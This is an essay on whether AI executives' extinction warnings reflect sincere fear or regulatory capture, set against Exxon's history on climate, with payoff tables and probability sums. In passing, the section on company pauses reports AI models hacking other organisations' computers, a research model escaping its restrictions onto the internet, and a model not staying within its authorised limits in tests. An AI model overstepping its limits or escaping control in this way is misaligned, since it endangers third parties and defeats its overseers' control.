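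The draft would override state and local rules on disclosing risks, outside audits and reporting serious incidents. Anthropic had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". The two positions are consistent only if the draft counts as a strong federal law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and "more than other frontier labs have done", but also "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House. If Congress adopted the override and weakened the federal duties, Anthropic would be less regulated than it is now.

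The draft does little to exclude small competitors. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind it, published in June, would apply only to developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual research spending on AI exceeds $1 billion. Anthropic and its largest rivals would pay for compliance, while a start-up would pay nothing until it met the same criteria.

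In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed a speed limit and safety thresholds, which go further than the October draft reportedly would. A company that gave warnings to obtain the October bill would have had no reason to demand more six weeks later, when the bill hadn't passed. But an essay costs less than a lobbying campaign, and Anthropic's next draft will show whether the company wants Congress to enact those ideas.

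### Whether open-weight models are the target

Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun think the companies want rules that would stop open-weight models. In October 2023 Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, and were creating fear of extinction for lobbyists to use. The same month, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of massive corporate lobbying. Two years later, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used its model in a largely automated spying campaign, he said people were promoting dubious studies "so that open source models are regulated out of existence". David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

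The mechanism they describe is plausible and doesn't depend on the size of the firm. A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch how people use it, block a customer or switch the model off, but a company that has published its model's parameters can't do any of this with other people's copies. If a law made developers shut down a dangerous model anywhere, or pay for whatever strangers did with altered versions, nobody could safely publish a powerful one. Early versions of SB 1047 worried open-source developers for this reason. Wiener later amended it so that the shutdown duty covered only models the developer still controlled.

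But SB 1047, the bill that open-weight developers feared most, was a good opportunity to regulate open models out of existence, and OpenAI sided with Meta against it. OpenAI has also published its own open-weight models since August 2025. The bills Anthropic supported mostly require disclosure, tests and incident reports, which publishers of open models can provide as well as anyone. Many of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, where American law is hard to enforce, so a costly American law could easily put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones.

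Anthropic's support for export controls is better evidence for Ng and LeCun, because on this one policy the company's warnings do come with a rule that would hurt competitors much more than Anthropic. Amodei has argued repeatedly that the United States should keep advanced chips from Chinese companies. This would slow several makers of open-weight models and reduce Nvidia's sales, while Anthropic would lose very little. He says the purpose is to stop authoritarian governments from getting powerful AI first, and many people who own no shares in Anthropic agree. The AI Now Institute, which studies the industry's power, says that arguments about existential risk reinforce the idea of an arms race with China and have helped justify aggressive export controls.

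The accusers have interests too. LeCun worked for Meta when he made these accusations, and Meta published its models' parameters. Wei and colleagues doubt that some talk of regulatory capture is sincere, because it comes from companies that would benefit from going unregulated. Their examples include LeCun, Andreessen and Delangue. The accusation may still be true, but it deserves the same skepticism as the executives' warnings.

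If Anthropic has been trying to capture the federal government, it has failed badly. Success would require officials to adopt its account of the danger, and they have not. The Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February 2026, and the president dismissed calls for a slowdown as "negative forces".

### Keeping rules weak or voluntary

A company can also capture regulation by preventing it. Wei and colleagues define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition covers laws that are too weak as well as laws that shut out competitors. In January and February 2024, they interviewed 17 experts on AI policy, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. They didn't contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

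Most of the experts feared weak regulation or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those experts doubted this was happening. One said that building barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", because the cost of training already keeps most people out. The other thought AI companies had not yet sold enough to have a market to protect. OpenAI and Anthropic now have.

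The channels of influence that came up most often were:

- Agenda-setting (15 of 17 interviews), which means steering what officials discuss. Companies warn of losing a race with China, or offer their own voluntary policies as the model for a law.
- Advocacy (13), including private meetings, dinners and lobbying.
- Academic capture (10), or influence over researchers who advise governments.
- Information management (9), such as withholding facts about how a company trained a model.
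- Status (7), because officials defer to people who seem brilliant or important.
- Media capture (7), which shapes what officials read.

An extinction warning could help companies win favourable regulation in several of these ways. Senators will probably meet an executive who tells them his product might destroy the world, and they may ask him how to write the law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek help from the companies that know most, which have a stake in the outcome. Their influence can extend to the content of the law, as in SB 53, which requires companies to publish the kind of safety policy that several of them had written for themselves.

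Wei and colleagues chose some of their interviewees by convenience and showed the experts a table of possible channels, which may have prompted their answers. The interviews also took place before any of the American laws discussed here had passed. Most of the experts did not think the companies had captured American AI policy at that point.

News coverage supports the same conclusion as the interviews. Birhane, Angius and colleagues read 100 articles for *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) and recorded 249 instances of what they considered mechanisms of capture. The arguments that most often accompanied these were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires less of it. Oil lobbyists make the same arguments. Talk of extinction was not among the leading arguments for weak rules. The counts are rough, because two readers working separately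 initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the articles and had to settle the rest by discussion. A quarter of the articles also came from a set that researchers had collected specifically on capture.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, also says that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and that they have usually done better by growing quickly while regulators left them alone.

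The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gave them another chance to do so. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Pichai, Huang and Brockman, who represented six companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding".

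The White House's one-page AI safety pact says the companies that signed it "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. A former negotiator of national-security agreements, writing in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, says a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can show that a company has broken such a promise. The companies say they "will" do only one thing, which is meet regularly about standards. He considers the pact less detailed than the voluntary commitments President Biden obtained in 2023. The pact has no penalties and doesn't require anyone to publish the audits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

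Critics saw Trump's "morally binding" AI pact as a way to avoid regulation. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define their own oversight. According to Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, Gary Marcus paraphrased the pact as an agreement "not to be regulated" and noted that it didn't mention slowing down, which Amodei and Altman had called for two weeks earlier. OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules less than three weeks before its president signed the voluntary pact.

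The critics are right about the text, though the accord does state that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A company could also sign it while asking Congress for more, as Anthropic did the following month. Refusing to sign would have been awkward for Anthropic, which the government had recently banned from the Pentagon. But if Congress treats the accord as a reason to wait, the companies will have avoided binding rules just by signing it.

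The extinction warnings don't explain that result well. Zuckerberg and Huang signed the same page as Amodei, though neither had ever given such a warning, and Trump wanted self-regulation anyway. A company that wants rules to stay voluntary would do better to say its product is safe, as Huang does. The warnings have instead encouraged Sanders and Casar to propose banning the most powerful AI, which no AI company has asked for.

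## Why people build what they say they fear

No AI company has asked for a ban, because each intends to build the technology it warns about. Newport, who accuses the companies of doom trolling, thinks no sincere person could both build the technology and warn about it. According to the incentives reading, a sincere person easily could, because of who entered the business, what competitors would do if one company held back, and who would suffer if things went wrong.

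### Who went into the business

Exxon descends from Standard Oil, which John D. Rockefeller founded in 1870, 107 years before James Black told Exxon's managers about the "super-interglacial". The company had hired people who could find, refine or sell oil, whatever they thought about the climate. The evidence of warming threatened existing wells, refineries and careers.

In AI the fear came before the companies, and for some founders it was a reason to start one. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought someone other than Google should do it first. The email, which came out years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, is better evidence than a speech because Altman wasn't writing for the public, though he did want Musk's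 support. Greg Brockman's private notes from 2017, which emerged in the same case, are less flattering, and in one he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion.

Anthropic began in a similar way. Astral Codex Ten recounts that Amodei, while still at OpenAI, hired Page Hedley, who suggested that the laboratories form a coalition and eventually work with an international body like NATO. OpenAI didn't do this, and in 2021 Amodei and about a dozen colleagues left to found Anthropic. They believed that more computing power would keep improving AI almost without limit, and that AI needed strong safeguards. Someone who believes both may well conclude that powerful AI is coming anyway and that careful people should build it.

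Fear of Google helped create OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI helped create Anthropic. The founders wanted to make AI safer, but each time they also added a competitor.

The companies then recruited people who shared the fear. When new employees have turned down other companies to join Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell those companies which responsible practice made them choose it. He says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". Zvi Mowshowitz, on thezvi, likes the idea but suspects that some candidates mention safety to fit in at Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September 2026, had left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026).

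This sorting explains why so many warnings come from inside the industry, but it also makes them weaker evidence. If researchers were already afraid of AI when they applied, their fear mostly reflects who chose to apply. People who think that building powerful AI is bound to end in disaster have little reason to join a laboratory, and Yudkowsky, who wants the work banned, has not joined one. The laboratories have therefore hired people who think that AI is dangerous but that people like themselves can manage it. They may be right, but they would find it hard to keep working there if they stopped believing the danger was manageable.

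The sorting was weaker at Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, which were large companies before anyone there had to think about superintelligence, and whose leaders mostly dismiss the danger. Coxon noticed a difference even between OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which he had worked for. In The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he says many people at OpenAI have not fully grasped the stakes, whereas people at Anthropic understand them but feel locked into a race.

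### The race

The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes pressure on each company and country "not to unilaterally slow". An example with two firms shows why this pressure exists and why oil companies behaved differently. The numbers are illustrative. Each is a firm's expected gain minus any harm it expects to suffer itself.

| What the two firms do | AI developers | Oil companies |
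|---|---|---|
| Both hold back (slow down, or cut output) | 8 each | 3 each |
| Both press ahead (race, or keep pumping) | 4 each | 6 each |
| Only one presses ahead | 10 for that firm, 2 for its rival | 7 for that firm, 1 for its rival |

Suppose an AI developer whose rival slows down gets a payoff of 8 by slowing too and 10 by racing. If the rival races, the developer gets 2 by slowing and 4 by racing. Racing gives the higher payoff in both cases, and the rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 4 when they could have had 8. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A rule that made both firms slow down would double each one's payoff, so a developer can race and ask for the rule at the same time without contradicting itself.

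An oil company also does better by pumping, whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 3 if the rival cuts output, and 6 instead of 1 if the rival pumps. But the two companies are better off when both pump than when both cut, so they keep pumping and fight any binding rule to cut output, which would reduce what each gets from 6 to 3.

The difference comes partly from who bears the harm. The payoff of 6 that each oil company gets when both pump leaves out nearly all the damage from warming, because farmers, coastal towns and later generations suffer it. When John Laurmann warned the American Petroleum Institute in 1980, he put the catastrophic effects in the late 2060s, when an executive then aged 55 would almost certainly be dead. An AI executive who expects extinction within ten years would expect himself and his children to be among the victims. If courts made each oil company pay 3.5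 for the damage from its own pumping, two companies that both pumped would get 2.5 each, less than if both cut output. Each would still pump if left to choose alone, but a rule that made both cut output would now leave both better off.

Restraint also costs an oil company more. If it cuts output, it sells less of its main product, whereas a developer that delays its next model can go on selling the current one. (Oil producers can gain from pumping less when scarcity raises the price, which is why OPEC exists. The 3 in the table stands for a cut through climate policy, where customers want less oil and the price falls as well.)

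The AI numbers are based on the assumption that a race would put the companies themselves in serious danger, which sceptics dispute. An executive who thinks extinction is a fantasy might expect 9 from a race instead of 4. He would expect to be better off if both firms raced than if both slowed, so he would oppose a rule just as an oil company does. Huang's and Zuckerberg's behaviour fits this.

Companies can also want a shared limit for reasons other than fear. In 1969 the American cigarette companies offered to stop advertising on television if Congress protected them from antitrust law. Much of that advertising only took customers from one another, so they could all save money by stopping together. Training AI models is expensive too, and developers might gain from slowing down together even if AI were harmless. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "commercial advantage".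 The two-firm example requires that condition, but a cartel would want it too. So although the example explains why a frightened company would ask for a rule, asking for one does not show that a company is frightened.

Real companies also face this choice more than once. A developer that breaks an agreement to slow down gets 10 instead of 8 in that round, but if its rival then races too, it loses 4 in every later round. The developer does better by keeping the agreement as long as it values each round at least a third as much as the one before, which isn't demanding. But the rival has to be able to detect cheating, which is one reason Amodei wants evaluators inside every company. The developer also has to expect later rounds. If it thinks the next model could decide the race permanently, it has much less reason to keep the agreement.

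Competition from China makes an agreement harder. Amodei thinks the leading American companies are within a few months of one another and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). If he's right and the Chinese companies kept up their pace, American developers could together delay by perhaps six months before losing their lead. The training pauses and delays of 2026 lasted only weeks.

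### Founders, investors and staff

The example treats a company as one player, but the people inside it stand to gain and lose different things. In November 2023, the directors of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Investors were then preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The directors had not accused him of endangering anyone, so the employees weren't taking a position on safety by backing him. But OpenAI had set up its board so that people without a financial stake could overrule those with one, and the board couldn't do so when most of the staff opposed it.

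Investors notice delays, even if they may ignore extinction when they price a share. Anthropic warned them in its prospectus that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors and hurt its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The disclosure makes it harder for shareholders to complain later. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may legally weigh its mission against profit, though nobody knows how they would do so if the two seriously conflicted.

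Founders stand to gain power and fame as well as money. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which makes simple greed a weaker explanation. David Krueger, a computer scientist who worried about AI before OpenAI existed, discussed executives' motives in testimony to Canadian legislators, published on openparliament.ca. He called the idea that their warnings are a public-relations stunt "demonstrably false" and thought they were desperate for something to defuse the race. But he said they also wanted to make a great deal of money and told themselves that somebody else would build AI if they didn't. He also thought that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity.

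An employee who fears the work can leave, but leaving usually costs money. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company, even though refusing could have cost him about $2 million in shares. OpenAI later backed down, but he couldn't have known that it would. He now puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%.

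Coxon gave up shares too. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. Alexander estimates that he probably lost millions. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, though, which would also profit if fear helped sell AI. At 27 and with his experience, he could probably find another well-paid job. Even so, very few people give up that much money to promote a story they don't believe.

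He had moved from training models to researching their safety only a week before he resigned. He wanted the companies to coordinate, and thought this might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, which makes it harder to treat his resignation as an exposé. He was worried about what the pressure to race would do later.

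Coxon's colleague Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right, that Anthropic was trying its best, and that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one, according to Axios. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at 70% unless the companies slowed down together or governments regulated them more strictly. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing before the stock-market listing. It would be odd marketing, because it would mean telling future shareholders that the company didn't know how to control what it was building.

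Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. This counts against the hype reading, because if the warnings were hype, we would expect the people with the most shares to be the calmest in private. But Marks works on safety, so the senior people he knows best may be unusually worried.

When the most worried employees leave, the company loses the people most likely to argue for stopping. Some return. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and later estimated about a 50% chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, while saying he expected humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence unless alignment improved.

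The money also gives people a reason to stay. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* put Anthropic's market value at roughly $1.63 trillion on 3 December. Existing shareholders may start selling on 15 December, when up to 303 million more shares become tradable, according to *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investment site. If many researchers resign after selling, that will suggest the shares had kept them there.

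### What the companies have given up

A company can issue warnings, or make promises it has not yet had to keep, without giving up much. An action is better evidence of fear if a company that wasn't afraid would not have taken it.

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months because it wasn't sure the model was safe. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime and became the best-known AI company in the world. Amodei's statement is the only evidence for that motive, but the delay hurt Anthropic commercially.

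The more recent delays came within a few months of 2026. In August, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. After a research model got on to the internet in September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In November, Amodei announced that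 Anthropic would postpone the first stage of training its next model from that month to January.

| Act | What the company gave up | Why a company without fear might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back its first Claude | About six months, and the lead over ChatGPT | The product was new and hard to predict |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training, summer 2026 | Two weeks at OpenAI, several at Anthropic | Their models had attacked other organisations' computers |
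| OpenAI stops training its most capable models, September 2026 | Less than two weeks | A model had escaped its restrictions |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales from October | Customers avoid a product that ignores its limits |
| Anthropic postpones its next model, November 2026 | At least six weeks | Better security also keeps thieves away from its models |

Most of these acts followed an accident. They show that the companies take accidents seriously, as an airline would, but they are weaker evidence that the companies fear human extinction. Shelving the release may have cost the most, because OpenAI had been about to sell the product.

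Anthropic's November delay is more informative because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also moved more than 100 employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. Dozens had already moved, mostly from teams that train and run models. If Anthropic had only wanted to look careful, it could have published the essay without reassigning these people.

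But the delay may not have cost shareholders anything. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though that doesn't show that investors liked the delay. According to the German article, a major stock index added Anthropic on the same day, which forces index funds to buy. The prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month, apparently the same one, and attributed it to protection against theft. If investors start to reward delays, a delay will become weaker evidence of fear, because a company could profit from one without being afraid.

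Anthropic's position on waiting periods closely fits the two-firm example, because it is asking for more restraint from everyone than it will accept alone. Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next, but Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days on its own.

Other actions suggest the opposite. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if a model's dangers outgrew its safeguards. The promise looked easy to keep then, and Anthropic dropped it in February 2026, as the models became more dangerous. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In the two-firm example, Anthropic had promised to slow down even if its rival raced, and so to accept a payoff of 2. Both a company that feared its rivals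 and one that only wanted money would want to escape such a promise.

OpenAI's record on promises is no better. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligence. By May 2024 the team's two leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Fortune reported that the team had never received its share.

Meanwhile the companies have kept spending. In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, mostly for data centres and chips. A company with commitments that large needs its revenue to keep growing, which makes a long pause harder to afford. The evaluators at METR estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company that stopped completely for six weeks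 would still make in one year the progress that previously took 92 weeks.

According to *AI leaders beg* (2026), a column republished by Ya Libnan, many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their strongest internal models, and some want to stop training new ones. If so, both companies are less cautious than many of their own staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that AI safety advocates, once Anthropic's closest allies, are increasingly criticizing the company.

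### Whether a sincere person would stop

Newport would hardly be impressed by six weeks, because he thinks sincere people would stop altogether. His objection is powerful because we judge people this way in most of life. For example, we wouldn't excuse a chemist for selling poison on the grounds that another shop might sell it too.

However, the oil industry shows why this argument is a poor test of belief. A reader commented on Newport's essay that he could have written the same paragraph about fossil-fuel companies in the 1970s. Exxon's managers had their own scientists' forecasts and kept selling oil. People often continue work they know is harmful. That AI executives continue theirs is therefore weak evidence that they don't believe their warnings, though it may still be evidence that they are doing wrong.

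Developers such as Amodei say they keep building because rivals, including authoritarian states, would continue without them. Whether this justifies continuing depends on how one company's departure would change the risk. Suppose a careful developer puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it keeps building. Its departure might raise the chance to 22% if rivals then paid less attention to safety, or lower it to 17% if they slowed down because a strong competitor had gone. A sincere developer should stop if leaving would lower the risk, but not if it would raise it.

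Some evidence supports each possibility. Amodei's account of recruitment suggests that a leading company can persuade others to copy its precautions. But competitors also copy a leader's speed. ChatGPT alarmed Google's managers, who reportedly declared a "code red", and within about three months Google had announced a rival chatbot. Mowshowitz argues that by racing to lead on safety, Anthropic encourages others to race too, and Amodei concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". He also says in a footnote that a company can influence others' safety practices without being in the lead, though less strongly. If so, Anthropic could keep some of its influence from second place, and the case for leading is weaker than the case for competing at all.

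Each company also tends to leave the decision to slow down to somebody else. In June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, while OpenAI responded to the same worry by saying that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. By mid-September the heads of the four biggest laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace "even at a cost", as Berkowitz (2026) put it in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. After that it was harder for any of them to say that its American rivals refused to slow down. Yet eleven weeks later there was no new law. Antitrust law and Chinese competition may each explain part of the delay, but neither prevents a company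 from doing more on its own.

### Sincerity and self-deception

An executive may honestly fear AI and still deceive himself about why he must be the one to build it. His belief that it must be him deserves more suspicion than his fear, because it lets him keep his company, his fortune and his place in history. Coxon described something similar at Anthropic, telling Mills that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pressing ahead.

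Internal documents would expose lying, as they did at the tobacco companies, because a liar would give one estimate of the danger in private and another in public. They would be less useful for detecting self-deception, since people who deceive themselves give the same estimate in both. For that, researchers would have to study how beliefs change with interests. They could ask the same people to estimate the risk, and their employer's ability to control it, before they joined a laboratory, after they received shares and after they left. If confidence in the employer rose after people received shares and fell after they left, that would suggest self-deception, though what they learned on the job could also have changed their views.

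It would also help to see what companies do when their stated reason for racing disappears. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany was nowhere near one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left. Nearly everyone else stayed and found other reasons to finish the work. If American and Chinese laboratories accepted limits that each side could verify, a company that had blamed the race would lose that reason for going at full speed. If it then found a new reason, its earlier explanation would look like an excuse.

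A company can make self-deception harder by deciding in advance what conditions would make it stop, and by letting people who own no shares in it judge whether those conditions have been met. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but he doesn't name the evidence that would persuade him. He has said that Anthropic will extend its current delay if safety progress is not satisfactory by January. If the company publishes its standard before then and lets the embedded evaluators apply it, outsiders will be able to judge the decision themselves instead of having to trust an explanation given afterwards.

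## What the reversal does to the climate analogy

### What an interested party's words are worth

Outsiders can rarely check an AI company's reasons, so most people have to decide how far to believe what it tells them. Suppose a listener gives catastrophe a 10% chance and then hears the head of an AI company warn of it. Suppose also that executives would give this warning with a probability of 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.3 if it isn't. These figures are made up, and readers can substitute their own. In 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 100, and the executive would warn in 60 of those. It would not be real in the other 900, and he would warn in 270 of those. The danger is therefore real in 60 of the 330 cases with a warning, so the listener should raise his estimate to about 18%.

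The same sum gives different answers for other speakers:

| What the listener hears | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it isn't | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning from someone who warns more often when there is danger | 0.6 | 0.3 | About 18% |
| A warning from someone who would warn either way | 0.6 | 0.6 | 10% |
| A warning from someone who warns more often when there is no danger | 0.3 | 0.6 | About 5% |
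| A denial from a company that nearly always denies | 0.9 | 0.95 | About 9.5% |
| An admission from the same company | 0.1 | 0.05 | About 18% |

Someone who thinks AI executives would say anything to raise money should ignore their warnings and stay at 10%, with no reason to go lower. People often treat the profit in a warning as a sign that AI is safe, but that follows only if companies warn more often when the danger isn't real. This could happen if a company that had discovered a real danger feared lawsuits and went quiet, as the oil companies did, while a company with a harmless product boasted about how frightening it was. But on this theory, Amodei and Altman should have become less vocal after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and instead they became more alarmed in 2026.

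The figures for denial and admission show why Exxon's accurate private projections are much stronger evidence than its advertisements. An oil company will deny the harm almost regardless of whether it is real, so its denial is almost no evidence either way. Reassurance about AI is weak evidence for the same reason. Jensen Huang may well believe that AI is harmless, but as the head of Nvidia he would have a reason to say so even if he didn't.

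Warnings also tend to come in groups. If three people reached their views separately and each gave a warning with a likelihood ratio of 2, the listener could multiply the ratios and arrive at 47%. Ten such people would take him past 99%. But colleagues don't reach their views separately. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the "end of the decade". The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that his colleague Evan Hubinger supported him with "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger was repeating Coxon's phrase, and the two men had worked in the same building on much the same evidence.

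Paul Christiano then spoke of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. He didn't work at Anthropic, but he and Amodei had made up OpenAI's entire safety team in 2017.

*Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research has put online with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, compares the chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, which he calls an absurdly high number. Palisade admits that it found these people through its own contacts, that those with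 something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety teams were overrepresented. Mary Phuong, also of DeepMind, tells viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

More than 350 people signed the 2023 statement on AI extinction risk, and the Center for AI Safety calls them a "historic coalition of experts". Because they signed as a coalition, their signatures count for far less than 350 separate opinions. They still count for more than one, since the signatories came from rival companies and from universities.

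### Whether motives matter

Yudkowsky and Soares think people should stop arguing about motives. In *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they write that whether talking about danger is profitable doesn't affect whether the danger is real. A superintelligent machine would do whatever its training had made it do, no matter what Altman once hoped to gain by describing it. They want readers to judge their book's argument instead, which is roughly that AI will have drives of its own, that it will probably pursue ends nobody intended, and that a superintelligence would have the means to kill everyone.

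This logic is right. A dishonest salesman can sell a dangerous product, so it is a mistake to infer that AI is safe because its makers are liars. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that one can infer "a little" about how far to trust the chief executives from the fact that their warnings are profitable.

However, a reader who follows their advice must decide whether training gives machines goals that nobody chose, and people who have spent their careers on machine learning disagree about that. Most readers can't settle the question, any more than they could check a climate model. They have to rely on testimony, so it matters who is testifying and what that person stands to gain. Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on testimony, listing worried people who have no corporate incentive. These include the late Pope, members of Congress, and Lina Khan, who put the risk at about 15% in 2023, when she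 was head of the Federal Trade Commission. These people are independent of the AI companies, but they know no more than an attentive reader about how a superintelligent machine would behave.

Their own history is better evidence. They say they told Altman and Musk, before OpenAI existed, that founding it seemed foolish, and later advised Amodei against his push to make AI systems larger. If that is accurate, they did not want to help these companies and have been giving the same warning since before the companies existed.

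### The parts of the analogy

The climate analogy combines several claims, and the reversal affects them differently.

| Part | Climate change | AI catastrophe | What the reversal changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting before the harm | Much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so late action can't undo the damage | People might be unable to take control back from an AI that had seized it | Nothing |
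| Quality of the forecasts | They rest on physics, and decades of temperature records bear them out | They rest on disputed arguments about intelligence, and there is no catastrophe to test them against | Nothing directly, but AI companies hold much of the evidence |
| Independent agreement | Scientists in many countries reached similar results, and so did the oil companies' own | Many researchers are worried, but they disagree widely about how much | The companies' agreement no longer counts as an admission against interest |
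| Who profits from which belief | A rich industry profits from doubt | Frontier developers may profit from alarm, and Nvidia and Meta from reassurance | A listener can't just believe the opposite of what the industry tells him |

Whether to act before a harm occurs depends on how bad it would be, how likely it is, and whether anyone could repair it afterwards, and these factors are the same whoever gives the warning. A town deciding whether to build a sea wall needn't care whether its concrete supplier fears floods, but it shouldn't rely on the supplier's word for how high the water will rise.

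On climate, people who distrusted the oil industry usually ended up closer to the truth, because the industry gained from doubt that the science didn't support. Distrusting the AI industry as a whole doesn't help settle whether AI is dangerous, because it means discounting both Amodei's warnings and Huang's reassurances.

Campaigns against people who warn about AI have mostly attacked their motives, so the forecasts of AI catastrophe also have not had to withstand the kind of attack that the oil industry paid for.

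### Measured harm and forecast harm

Sasha Luccioni objected that climate change is already hurting people while extinction by AI is hypothetical. Her objection would apply even if nobody from an AI company had signed the extinction statement. She thought it misleading to rank AI with climate change and pandemics, but the statement, reproduced in VICE's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’*, named pandemics and nuclear war, not climate change. A danger can deserve attention before it has hurt anybody. A nuclear war is also hypothetical, and few people think governments should wait for one before taking precautions.

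Her argument about measurement is stronger. Scientists can observe the warming and count some of the people who die in a heatwave, but nobody can observe an extinction in advance. Defenders of the analogy can answer that AI should be compared with climate science around 1980, when climate change was also a forecast and acting on it would have been cheapest. Exxon's scientists in the early 1980s didn't expect to be able to tell human-caused warming from natural variation until about 2000.

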